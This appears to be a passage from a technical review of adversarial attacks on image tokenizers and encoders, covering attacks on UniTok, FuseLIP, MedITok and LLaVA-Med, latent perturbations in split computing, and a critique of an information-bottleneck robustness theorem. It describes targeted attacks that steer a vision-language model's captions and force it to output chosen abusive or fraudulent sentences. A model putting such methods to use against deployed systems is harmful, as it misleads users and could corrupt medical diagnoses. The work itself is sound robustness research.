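- With both quantised, the difference is 0, and the search has no direction to follow.

Some of the advantage of measuring before quantisation may therefore come from better directions as well as a better choice of image. Both effects should fade once the vectors have moved across several cells, because the displacements before and after quantisation are then nearly equal. This fits the results at 8/255, where the four objectives differ by less than six points on FuseLIP-S and by about two on FuseLIP-B.

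### Comparison with end-to-end attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured accuracy under the encoding attack and under end-to-end attacks on the same systems. UniTok classifies an image by comparing its encoding with text encodings, as CLIP does. The researchers also tested a vision-language model that takes UniTok's output as input and answers questions about images.

The encoding attack used 100 steps of APGD. For classification, the end-to-end attack was AutoAttack with a straight-through estimator at the quantiser. For question answering, the end-to-end attack combined three searches, one that lowered the probability of the correct answer and two that targeted the answers "maybe" and "word".

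| System | Dataset | Clean | Encoding attack, 2/255 | End-to-end, 2/255 | Encoding attack, 4/255 | End-to-end, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | Imagenette | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| UniTok | Caltech101 | 85.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| UniTok | ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP-S | Imagenette | 86.0% | 70.7% | 2.6% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP-B | Imagenette | 93.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
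| UniTok with language model | VQAv2 questions | 73.2% | 43.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 8.5% |
| UniTok with language model | OK-VQA questions | 59.6% | 27.5% | 2.1% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| UniTok with language model | GQA questions | 68.0% | 46.2% | 13.4% | 41.8% | 10.0% |

The encoding attack lowered UniTok's classification accuracy nearly as much as an end-to-end attack. With FuseLIP-B at 2/255, however, accuracy was 68 percentage points higher under the encoding attack than under the end-to-end attack. Testing FuseLIP-B with the encoding attack alone would therefore suggest that it withstands changes of this size on most images, although an attacker with access to the whole model can make it fail on nearly all of them. The gap is also wide for questions, at 25 to 33 points.

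These results qualify the claim by Bhagwatkar and colleagues that the encoding attack often performs close to end-to-end attacks. They based it on three Imagenette classifiers, which did not include FuseLIP. They do say that the encoding attack is worse at small budgets, but only slightly.

The comparison behind their statement used 100 steps of APGD for both attacks, whereas the FuseLIP figures compare a single APGD search with the four attacks in AutoAttack. That difference probably explains little of the gap, because 100 steps of end-to-end APGD at 2/255 cut FuseLIP-B's accuracy from 71.8% to 7.4% on a task where it must find the right match for an image and a text.

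The head, the part of the model that reads the tokens, may explain more of FuseLIP-B's resistance. One of the three classifiers uses a separately trained transformer to read the quantised output of TiTok-BL128, the same tokenizer that FuseLIP-B uses. If the encoding attack is nearly as strong as an end-to-end attack on that classifier, FuseLIP-B's resistance must come largely from its head. Comparing UniTok with FuseLIP cannot show whether the head is responsible, because the two also differ in tokenizer and training data.

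The end-to-end figures are also uncertain, because they depend on an approximate gradient at the quantiser. This hardly matters when accuracy is already close to zero, but it could matter for the 14.4% accuracy that remains on VQAv2, or for a defended system. Prescott and colleagues found that a straight-through attack can have little effect through a quantiser. They placed audio codecs in front of the speech recogniser Whisper and allowed changes of up to 0.005 to a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. Under the straight-through attack, Whisper's word error rate was about 7% with each of three codecs, compared with 5.25% on clean speech without a codec.

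Their alternative replaces the nearest codebook entry, during the search only, with a weighted average of all the entries. Entry eⱼ gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖z − eⱼ‖² / τ)

where τ is a temperature that the search lowers from about 1 to 0.1. For a value of 0.4 and the entries 0 and 1, the average is 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1, so it approaches the true quantised value of 0 while remaining differentiable. The attack then runs against the real quantiser. It raised the error rate well above that of the straight-through attack when the codec used few or a moderate number of quantisation stages.

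The experiment does not show how much the quantiser alone contributed. Prescott and colleagues' straight-through attack treated the whole codec, including its encoder and decoder, as the identity on the backward pass. Bhagwatkar and colleagues bypassed only the quantiser, a much milder approximation.

### Token counts in successful and failed attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many of TiTok's 128 tokens changed when they ran the encoding attack on 500 ImageNet images. They averaged the counts separately for attacks that fooled FuseLIP and attacks that did not.

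| Model | Budget | Tokens changed, successful attacks | Tokens changed, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S | 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| FuseLIP-B | 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| FuseLIP-S | 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| FuseLIP-B | 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At 4/255, even the failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 tokens, a flip rate of 98%. If all 8,192 codebook entries were equally common, two unrelated images would agree on 0.016 tokens on average. An image can therefore keep its label even when its tokens differ from the original's almost as much as an unrelated image's would.

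FuseLIP must therefore recognise many images from tokens that hardly overlap with the original ones. Many of the new tokens may be close substitutes for the old ones, either because their codebook entries lie close together or because the model learned to treat them alike. Counting changed tokens cannot test this explanation, because every change has the same weight in the count.

At the smaller budget of 2/255, the flip rate separated successful attacks from failed ones much more clearly for FuseLIP-S than for FuseLIP-B. Failed attacks on FuseLIP-S changed 60% of the tokens and successful ones 97%, while for FuseLIP-B the figures were 92% and 96%. The successful and failed attacks also involved different images, and an image whose tokens are hard to change may be easier to classify for other reasons.

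Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that changing the indices is not enough for an effective attack and that this supports attacking the vectors. The first conclusion follows from the counts, but the second needs more evidence because they did not report how far the vectors moved in the successful and failed attacks.

### Reconstructions and captions

A tokenizer's decoder can turn attacked tokens back into a picture, which shows the damage without relying on a classifier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the untargeted encoding attack on three tokenizers for 2,500 steps at 4/255 and 8/255, and judged the reconstructions by eye. TiTok's were the most distorted, while those of FlexTok, which can use a varying number of tokens, still showed clearly recognisable subjects. The team suggests that structural differences between the tokenizers may explain this. The attack had been similarly effective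 against classifiers built on TiTok and FlexTok, so a recognisable reconstruction does not imply a correct label.

For the targeted attack, Bhagwatkar and colleagues used only the UniTok tokenizer to alter an input image over 2,000 steps, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, so that its vectors moved towards those of a guide image. They then asked the vision-language model built on UniTok to caption the altered image. The model described the unrelated scene in the guide image instead of the picture a person would see.

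This gives the attacker control over the subject of the caption but not its exact wording, and the message must be something an image can depict. In a separate end-to-end attack with access to the language model, Bhagwatkar and colleagues made the same system output chosen sentences word for word, including abusive and fraudulent ones unrelated to the picture. They illustrate each attack with three images and report no success rates, so the examples show that both attacks are possible but not how often they work.

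## One encoding with several uses

An encoder often serves more than one head, and an attack can break one head while another keeps working. Kos and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where an attack that nearly always fooled a classifier could still fail to produce a matching reconstruction. The measured accuracy of an encoder under attack therefore depends on which head is tested.

### Two heads on one image encoder

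Pulfer and colleagues fitted two heads to a small DINOv2 encoder, one to classify photographs and one to segment them. They ran an end-to-end attack against each head, plus an encoding attack that moved the patch tokens without using either head. They set the same image distortion target for every attack, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean the images are closer. At 40 decibels, the typical error is about 2.6 levels out of 255. The segmentation score in the table measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

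| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| End-to-end, on classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| End-to-end, on segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Encoding attack | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The encoding attack damaged each head almost as much as the attack designed for that head. The attack on segmentation left 40.6% of the classifications correct, while the attack on classification transferred quite well to segmentation.

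Damage can also vary within a single use. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, at the same level of distortion. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions with numeric answers, but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions. Guessing probably explains part of that difference, since a model can get many yes/no questions right without using the image.

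In the DINOv2 experiment, both heads took the encoder's features directly as input. A tokenizer's decoder can instead turn the tokens back into an image for an ordinary image classifier.

### Four tokenizers and three kinds of medical image

Loughzali and colleagues compared these routes on medical images using four tokenizers. LlamaGen VQ-16 has a single learned codebook, FSQ rounds each coordinate as Mentzer and colleagues proposed, and UniTok and MedITok share a design with eight codebooks. Only MedITok was made for medicine. In *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*, Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025) started from UniTok's encoder weights and trained it further on 33 million medical images, then on 2.4 million image-caption pairs.

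The test images came from three public collections, each reduced to a yes/no diagnosis:

- Kermany: chest X-rays, with pneumonia or normal
- APTOS: photographs of the retina, with or without diabetic retinopathy serious enough for a referral
- ISIC: close-up images of skin lesions, malignant or benign

Loughzali and colleagues used 256 images from each collection, half from each class, and tested three uses of the encoding. In the decoded use, the tokenizer's decoder rebuilds the image and an image classifier diagnoses it. In the direct use, a linear head takes the quantised vectors as input. In the third use, LLaVA-Med receives the encoding and answers questions about the image. They tested the third use only with MedITok.

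Their main attacks all ran for 50 steps under an ℓ∞ budget:

- The end-to-end attack uses the correct diagnosis and raises the classifier's loss in the decoded use. Its gradient passes through the classifier, decoder, quantiser and encoder.
- The encoding attack is the one that pushes each vector to the nearest edge of its quantisation cell and beyond. It needs only the tokenizer's weights.
- The control is the version that stops rewarding movement after a flip.

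The size of the budget is uncertain by a factor of two. Loughzali and colleagues say in one place that it applies to pixel values rescaled from −1 to 1, which would make 2/255 a change of one level out of 255. Elsewhere they say it applies to the ordinary pixel scale, which would make it two levels. This uncertainty affects comparisons with other researchers' budgets, but not comparisons within the study.

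### AUC

The results are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of diseased images a test correctly flags against the share of healthy images it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

Suppose a head gives two diseased images scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy images scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs that match a diseased image with a healthy one, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

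An AUC far below 0.5 means that the head consistently ranks healthy images above diseased ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of A into 1 − A, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes, so a head with an AUC of 0.1 separates the classes as well as one with 0.9. In ordinary diagnostic research, such a low AUC usually points to a mistake, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, advise clinicians to check whether they have set the direction of the test backwards. Under attack there may be no such mistake, because the head learned its direction from clean images and the attack has reversed the ranking.

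An attack can lower accuracy without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack halves all four scores in the example, their order stays the same and so does the AUC. But with a threshold of 0.5, the head then classifies every image as healthy, and its accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. A use that keeps a high AUC under attack may therefore still give many wrong diagnoses at the threshold chosen on clean images.

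### Opposite effects on decoding and direct classification

The table gives average AUCs over the three collections at a budget of 2/255.

| Tokenizer | Attack | Decoded use | Direct use | Tokens flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | None | 0.945 | 0.863 | – |
| VQ-16 | End-to-end | 0.005 | 0.762 | 85.0% |
| VQ-16 | Control | 0.940 | 0.864 | 96.7% |
| VQ-16 | Encoding | 0.901 | 0.836 | 98.0% |
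| MedITok | None | 0.954 | 0.919 | – |
| MedITok | End-to-end | 0.000 | 0.744 | 81.3% |
| MedITok | Control | 0.951 | 0.868 | 99.3% |
| MedITok | Encoding | 0.923 | 0.239 | 98.6% |
| UniTok | None | 0.946 | 0.907 | – |
| UniTok | End-to-end | 0.000 | 0.764 | 83.4% |
| UniTok | Control | 0.939 | 0.886 | 99.0% |
| UniTok | Encoding | 0.921 | 0.721 | 99.0% |
| FSQ | None | 0.847 | 0.855 | – |
| FSQ | End-to-end | 0.000 | 0.780 | 43.7% |
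| FSQ | Control | 0.842 | 0.764 | 96.5% |
| FSQ | Encoding | 0.850 | 0.769 | 80.6% |

The end-to-end attack reduced the AUC of the decoded use to 0.013 or less with every tokenizer, so almost every diseased image scored below almost every healthy one. The AUC of the direct use was still 0.74 to 0.78. On MedITok, the encoding attack harmed the direct use more, reducing its AUC from 0.919 to 0.239, while the AUC of the decoded use fell only from 0.954 to 0.923. Loughzali and colleagues call this difference between uses path-dependence and conclude that a single number is not enough to describe how robust a tokenizer is.

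The end-to-end results only weakly support that conclusion. The attack's objective included the decoder and the image classifier, so it broke the use it targeted, and any effect on direct classification was a side effect. Loughzali and colleagues did not run an end-to-end attack on the direct head. Such an attack would probably have done far more damage, since end-to-end attacks reduced the accuracy of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tokenizer-based classifiers to almost zero. The figures of 0.74 to 0.78 therefore measure how well an attack on one use transfers to another.

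The image classifiers were already fragile without a tokenizer. When Loughzali and colleagues attacked them directly, AUC was 0.00 on every collection at every budget. Passing the image through a tokenizer did not protect the classifiers, but the collapse of the decoded use does not show that the tokenizer is at fault.

The encoding attack gives a fairer comparison because its objective included neither head. It affected the direct use much more than the decoded use for MedITok, and clearly more for UniTok. For VQ-16, it affected the decoded use more, with a fall of 0.044 compared with 0.027 for the direct use. The larger effect on the direct use therefore holds mainly for the two tokenizers with eight codebooks. The number of codebooks may not be the reason, since the study included only one such design.

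It also depends on the budget. The next table shows results for MedITok under the encoding attack at different budgets, again averaged over the three collections. Displacement is in the encoder's own units.

| Budget | Displacement | Direct use | Decoded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.919 | 0.954 |
| 0.5/255 | 16.2 | 0.827 | 0.950 |
| 1/255 | 31.1 | 0.601 | 0.943 |
| 2/255 | 50.2 | 0.239 | 0.923 |
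| 4/255 | 65.3 | 0.126 | 0.805 |
| 8/255 | 72.4 | 0.097 | 0.704 |

At 8/255, the decoded use lost about a quarter of its AUC, so it was more resistant than the direct use but still vulnerable. The smallest budget allows changes of at most half a pixel level, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store exactly.

### What survives in the decoded picture

The decoded pictures help explain the difference. For clean photographs of the retina, MedITok's reconstructions had a PSNR of 35.4 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about four levels out of 255. Under the encoding attack at 2/255, the PSNR fell to 32.0 decibels, or about six levels. Nearly all the tokens had changed, yet the decoder produced almost the same picture. Many different token sequences apparently decode to similar images, and the image classifier receives only the decoded image.

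At 8/255, the PSNR for the retinal images fell to 16.3 decibels, an error of about 39 levels, but the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.880 on them. Its AUC was lower on chest X-rays (0.626) and skin lesions (0.607), although those reconstructions had higher PSNR. The size of the distortion in the picture, like displacement in the encoding, is a poor guide to whether the classifier can still make the diagnosis.

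In the direct use, the attack reversed much of the information about disease without destroying it. MedITok's AUC for the retina at 8/255 was 0.038. Anyone who knew that all the images had been attacked could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.962, nearly as good as the 0.987 on clean images. An attack that scattered the encodings at random would have brought the AUC to about 0.5. UniTok's average AUC at 4/255 was close to that, at 0.52.

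A reversal is surprising from an attack that uses no labels. It may occur because pushing an encoding away from its starting point tends to carry it across the middle of the data to the other side, as the cosine attack did in the two-dimensional example with a linear head. Loughzali and colleagues did not examine which directions the encodings moved in, so this explanation is a guess.

### Medical training and fragility

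MedITok had the highest clean AUC in both uses but lost the most in the direct use. Under the encoding attack at 2/255, it lost 74% of its clean AUC, compared with 21% for UniTok, 10% for FSQ and 3% for VQ-16. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that training on medical images does not provide robustness.

Tests on clean images would not have revealed the problem. Ma and colleagues evaluated decoded and direct classification, and MedITok had the best average result in each. With linear heads on five medical datasets, its average AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.929 for UniTok. Under the encoding attack of Loughzali and colleagues, UniTok scored higher than MedITok, and the gap grew from about 0.01 to 0.48.

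MedITok's encoder began as a copy of UniTok's, so the two are more closely matched than most pairs. Comparing them still cannot isolate the effect of the medical data, because Ma and colleagues also added a training stage in which the quantised vectors had to match the features of BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The medical data, the added stage or the extra training itself could have made the encoding easier to move in a harmful direction.

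### Flipping tokens without moving far

The next table compares the control with the encoding attack at 2/255, averaged over the three collections.

| Tokenizer | Displacement, control | Displacement, encoding attack | Direct AUC, control | Direct AUC, encoding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 35.9 | 75.3 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 21.6 | 50.2 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 11.3 | 22.8 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
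| FSQ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.764 | 0.769 |

For MedITok, the encoding attack and the control attack both flipped about 99% of the tokens. The control moved the encoding less than half as far, and the AUC was 0.868 after it, compared with 0.239 after the encoding attack. This rules out the token flip rate as an explanation of the harm much more clearly than the counts of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which compared successful and failed attacks on different images.

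FSQ is an exception. The two attacks moved its encoding about equally far and did about equal harm, even though the control flipped 96.5% of tokens and the encoding attack 80.6%. This fits the view that flips matter less than movement, but it also means the control did not work as intended on this tokenizer. FSQ has no learned codebook, so Loughzali and colleagues had to measure its cell edges from the rounding thresholds instead.

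Loughzali and colleagues attribute the harm to displacement past the cell boundary. However, the direct head reads the vectors after quantisation, so moving them further does harm only by replacing the original entry with a more distant or less suitable one. In the earlier example with whole-number entries, moving a value from 0.49 to 0.51, where the control can stop, changes the head's input by 1, while moving it from 0.49 to 5.30 changes the input by 5. Displacement after quantisation would measure this effect more directly, but they recorded displacement only before quantisation.

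### Answers from LLaVA-Med

The third use tests a head that the attacker never sees. Ma and colleagues built a version of LLaVA-Med with MedITok as its image encoder and trained it on medical images with captions and questions. Loughzali and colleagues attacked the encoder alone, using 20 images from each collection, and then gave the altered images to the complete model.

The table covers questions about scan type and body part. It includes only the 99 image-question pairs that the model answered correctly on clean images.

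| Budget | Attack | Tokens flipped | Displacement | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Encoding | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| 2/255 | Control | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 4/255 | Encoding | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| 4/255 | Control | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 8/255 | Encoding | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |
| 8/255 | Control | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |

The flip rate was already close to its maximum at 2/255, so it cannot explain the fall from 59% to 1%. At 8/255, the model described both a chest X-ray and a photograph of a retina as images of the abdomen showing the liver.

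These are easy questions, and the 1% figure does not apply to diagnoses. On chest X-rays, the model said that there was no pneumonia in all 20 clean images, ten of which showed it, so there was no real diagnostic ability for an attack to destroy. On the other two collections, accuracy changed as follows:

| Diagnosis | Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | Encoding | 85% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
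| Retinopathy | Control | 85% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Malignancy | Encoding | 80% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Malignancy | Control | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The control did more harm here than on the easy questions. At 8/255 it lowered accuracy by 15 points on retinal images and 20 on skin lesions, while random noise of the same size caused no loss on either. With 20 images per collection, those drops amount to only three and four images, but they still count against the claim by Loughzali and colleagues that the control leaves every answer intact.

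The attack caused errors in one direction for lesions and in both directions for retinas. At a budget of 4/255, the encoding attack made the model classify as benign all six malignant lesions it had previously recognised, but it changed none of the ten correct answers for benign lesions. The model was in effect labelling every lesion benign, which also explains the accuracy of 50%. At the same budget, the model classified all seven healthy eyes as diseased and six of the ten diseased eyes as healthy.

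At this budget, the attack largely reversed how MedITok's direct head ranked the skin images, with an AUC of 0.228. The same attack on the same encoder can make another head fail differently, by giving every lesion the same answer.

### How far displacement explains the harm

As the budget grew, MedITok's displacement and the harm increased together in both the direct use and LLaVA-Med. But a larger budget also gives the search more freedom in every other respect, so this cannot show that displacement alone caused the harm. A better test compares different attacks on the same encoder at similar displacements.

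At 0.5/255, the encoding attack moved MedITok's encodings by 16.2 on average, and the direct use had an AUC of 0.827. The control at 2/255 moved them further, by 21.6, but the AUC was higher, at 0.868. The difference in AUC is small, but it suggests that the harm depends on more than distance, and that the two attacks also differ in which direction they move the encodings or which vectors they move most.

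The results are consistent across the three collections. At 2/255, the encoding attack had the smallest displacement on the retina collection and did the most harm there.

| Collection | Displacement | Clean direct AUC | Attacked direct AUC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 45.8 | 0.987 | 0.134 | 0.853 |
| Chest X-rays | 52.0 | 0.938 | 0.204 | 0.734 |
| Skin lesions | 52.9 | 0.834 | 0.378 | 0.456 |

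Each collection has its own linear head, with its own boundary and margins, so equal displacements can have different effects. The AUC for skin lesions was also lower before the attack, so it could fall less, but even the AUCs after the attack are in the reverse of the order expected from displacement.

VQ-16's encodings moved furthest, by 75.3, but its direct AUC fell by only 0.027. Loughzali and colleagues rightly warn against comparing displacements between tokenizers, since each encoder has its own scale. Dividing by the average distance between clean encodings would have removed much of that problem. But even within VQ-16, more than doubling the displacement, from the control's 35.9 to 75.3, lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. The AUC fell to 0.71 only when the displacement reached about 124, at 8/255.

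VQ-16's quantiser scales every vector to a standard length before looking up the nearest entry, but the attack measured the distance to the cell edges without that scaling. The search may therefore have used part of its budget to make vectors longer or shorter, which has no effect on the tokens. VQ-16's resistance is also uncertain, because an attack that accounted for the scaling might do more harm.

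Chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects. Loughzali and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a formula by Hanley and McNeil, which the clinical study *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* uses for planning, provides a rough standard error. For a single collection with 128 images in each class, it is about 0.03 at an AUC of 0.239 and 0.02 at 0.868. MedITok's gap of 0.63 between the control and the encoding attack is far larger. VQ-16's fall of 0.027 is about one standard error, and the difference between 0.827 and 0.868 is not decisive either. For differences this small on the same images, He and colleagues recommend the DeLong test, which accounts for the overlap between the samples.

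For MedITok, there is therefore strong evidence that flipping tokens does little harm by itself and that moving the encoding further usually does more. This evidence does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction. An experiment could do so by moving the same vectors equally far in random directions and comparing the AUC with that of the encoding attack. The random noise in the LLaVA-Med test cannot replace this experiment, because it was random in the pixels and the reported figures do not include how far it moved the encoding.

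## Changing compressed features in transit

In split computing, an attacker on the network between the device and the server can apply a latent perturbation, which changes the encoding but not the image.

### Access to the channel

Zhang and colleagues assume an insecure wireless link, but ordinary network security can often prevent this kind of attack. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a two-stage system for detecting radio jamming and considers an attacker who alters the sensor measurements at the gateway between the stages. Random changes got past the second stage at most 13.5% of the time, while replayed measurements did so 93.7% of the time. The proposed remedy does not depend on the classifier. The two ends of the link authenticate each other and attach a one-time number to each message, so the receiver can reject replays.

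Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, argue that homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation are too demanding for small devices. Those techniques let a server compute on data it cannot read, but a device needs only message authentication to detect a change in transit, which takes far fewer resources.

Authentication does not help when the sender is the attacker. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies connected vehicles that send one another encodings of their surroundings. A vehicle running compromised software can sign its altered encodings like any other participant.

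### What a budget means without pixels

For images, a small perturbation budget roughly corresponds to changes a person wouldn't notice. People don't look at encodings, so the budget has no such meaning there. Zhang and colleagues still use norm limits, noting that researchers in cybersecurity and wireless communication do the same, and describe such limits as a worst case for resilience. But the limits cover only attackers who keep to them, and an attacker who controls the channel can replace the whole message.

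Zhang and colleagues also use ε in two senses. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the mean squared change, so the typical change is √ε. For an image with values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 means a change of at most 2.6 levels out of 255 under ℓ∞, but a typical change of about 25 levels under ℓ2, which is easily visible.

Wang and colleagues tie the budget to the size of the features. If f is the receiving vehicle's own encoding, the attacker may change value i by at most

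ε · max(|fᵢ|, average of |f|)

With ε = 1 and a receiver's encoding of (4, 0, 2), the average is 2 and the limits are 4, 2 and 2. Multiplying every encoding by ten multiplies the limits by ten, so the same ε allows the same relative change at any scale. These limits can still allow large changes, since at ε = 1 an attacker can alter a value by as much as the receiver's own value at that position.

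An attack budget can also be compared with the noise that a channel adds anyway. Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of simulated interference to encodings from layer 20 of VGG19, an image classifier that they had retrained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points at the "severe" setting, where 30% of the images received noise, and by 8.3 points at the "extreme" setting, where 50% did. The loss among the affected images was therefore about 2 and 17 points, respectively. A budget set at the level of severe noise would at least limit attacks to changes that the system has to tolerate in normal use.

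If the device sends codebook indices, the smallest possible change is to swap one index for another, so the number of altered indices is a more natural limit on the attack than a norm.

### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues argue from information theory that an encoding is harder to attack than an input. Let X, Y and Z be the image, label and encoding of a randomly chosen example. The mutual information between label and encoding is

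I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the encoding is known. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. An encoding that settles the label carries all 2.30 nats, and one unrelated to the label carries none.

The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing an encoding, which minimises

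I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

The first term favours discarding detail about the image, the second favours keeping what identifies the label, and β sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues treat each layer of a network as an encoding of this kind.

Their first premise is that I(Y;Z) measures robustness at the layer that produces Z. Processing cannot add information about the label, so the prediction Ŷ carries no more of it than the encoding does, and the encoding no more than the image:

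I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

The inequality holds, but it gives only an upper limit on what a head could achieve. Suppose an attacker swaps the encodings of all cats and dogs. The encodings still identify the animal perfectly, so the mutual information is unchanged, yet a head trained on clean encodings is wrong every time. An attack did something similar to MedITok's direct head on retinal images, reversing the ranking without destroying the information.

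### The trade-off with dimension

The second step concerns the size of the encoding. Let Z̃ be the encoding after an attack in transit. Zhang and colleagues state that

I(Y;Z̃) = I*(Y;Z) − O(|Z||Y| / √n)

Here I* is the information an ideal encoding of this type would carry, |Z| is the number of distinct encodings, |Y| is the number of classes, and n is the number of training examples. A smaller encoding shrinks the last term, which should help robustness, but it may also lower I* because it has less room for information that identifies the label.

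The last term comes from an earlier theorem, where it is the upper limit on the error in estimating mutual information from a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker, who wants to reduce performance, pushes the information down to the lower end of the range this limit allows. But the limit applies to errors from having too few examples, and it gives no reason to expect an attack to reach it or stop there.

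The bound is also extremely loose. An encoding of ten binary values has 1,024 possible states. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, |Z||Y|/√n is roughly 900, and each additional binary value doubles it. The label carries at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the bound rules out no outcome unless the constant hidden in the O is tiny.

### Equal distortion in the input and the encoding

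The main theorem compares an attack on the image with one on the encoding. Let X′ be the attacked image and Z′ its encoding. Zhang and colleagues define information distortion as the label information that is present in the image but missing from the encoding. The proof goes as follows:

1. For the attack in transit, the distortion is I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z̃).
2. For the attack on the image, it is I(X′;Y) − I(Y;Z′).
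3. Assume that the two distortions are equal.
4. The attacked image comes from the original, so it carries no more information about the label: I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).
5. It follows that I(Y;Z′) ≤ I(Y;Z̃), so the attack on the image leaves less information in the encoding.

Suppose the clean image carries 2.3 nats of information about the label, the attacked image carries 2.0, and both distortions are 0.5 nats. The encoding then keeps 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 nats after the attack on the image and 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8 nats after the attack in transit.

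The difference arises entirely because step 2 of the proof omits the 0.3 nats that the attack on the image removed before the encoder ran. The theorem therefore compares losses that total 0.8 and 0.5 nats when measured from the clean image. If the total losses were equal, the two encodings would carry the same amount of information.

To support their first premise, Zhang and colleagues also assume that an imperceptible attack leaves the true mutual information unchanged. If this assumption also holds for the image, I(X′;Y) equals I(X;Y), and the inequality in step 5 becomes an equality. The theorem then predicts no advantage for the encoding when the attacked image looks the same to a person, which is the case of interest.

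Another weakness of step 4 is that it requires the attacked image to depend on the label only through the original image, whereas PGD uses the label directly. This is harmless if the image fully determines the label. But if some images are ambiguous, an attack that uses the label can add information about it to the pixels, so the attacked image may carry more label information than the original.

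Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper layers by replacing the image with an earlier layer's encoding, and they conclude that late layers are more robust than early ones. The same objections apply.

### The test on handwritten digits

To relate the theory to accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST that reached 99.4% accuracy on clean images. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget to attack the image and, separately, the output of the second convolutional layer. They also estimated the mutual information with five methods. The table includes one of these, CPC, which estimates a lower bound.

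| ε | Accuracy, input attack | Accuracy, latent perturbation | Information, input attack | Information, latent perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| 0.06 | 56.4% | 80.0% | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 0.08 | 13.5% | 52.3% | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 1.51 | 1.81 |

At the same ε, the latent perturbation did less harm than the input attack. But the same ε does not mean the same information distortion, and the result depends on the scale of the encoding. If an engineer multiplied the encodings by 0.75 and adjusted the next layer to compensate, a latent perturbation of 0.06 would have the effect that one of 0.08 has now. The latent attack would then do more harm at that budget, leaving 52.3% accuracy compared with 56.4% for the input attack.

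The estimates of mutual information also undermine its use as a measure of robustness. At ε = 0.10, accuracy under the input attack was 1.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, yet the CPC estimate of the remaining information was 1.51 of a possible 2.30 nats. The other two lower-bound methods gave 1.19 and 0.45. If the CPC estimate is right, the encodings still held most of the information a head would need, and this particular head decoded them incorrectly.

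The remaining two methods estimate upper limits, and their lowest values in the test were 8.61 and 5.08 nats. A label with ten classes carries at most 2.30 nats, so these limits exclude no possible value. Zhang and colleagues accept the five sets of estimates because all five follow the same downward trend.

### Depth and the ImageNet results

The larger experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. At ε = 0.01, all ten attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on a ResNet-152 with a bottleneck succeeded more often on the input than on the encoding. They then attacked two networks without bottlenecks at different depths. Each network has five blocks of layers, and the table gives the success rates of PGD on the image and on the output of three of the blocks.

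| Network | ε | Input | First block | Third block | Fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.009 | 99.8% | 93.7% | 71.5% | 19.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
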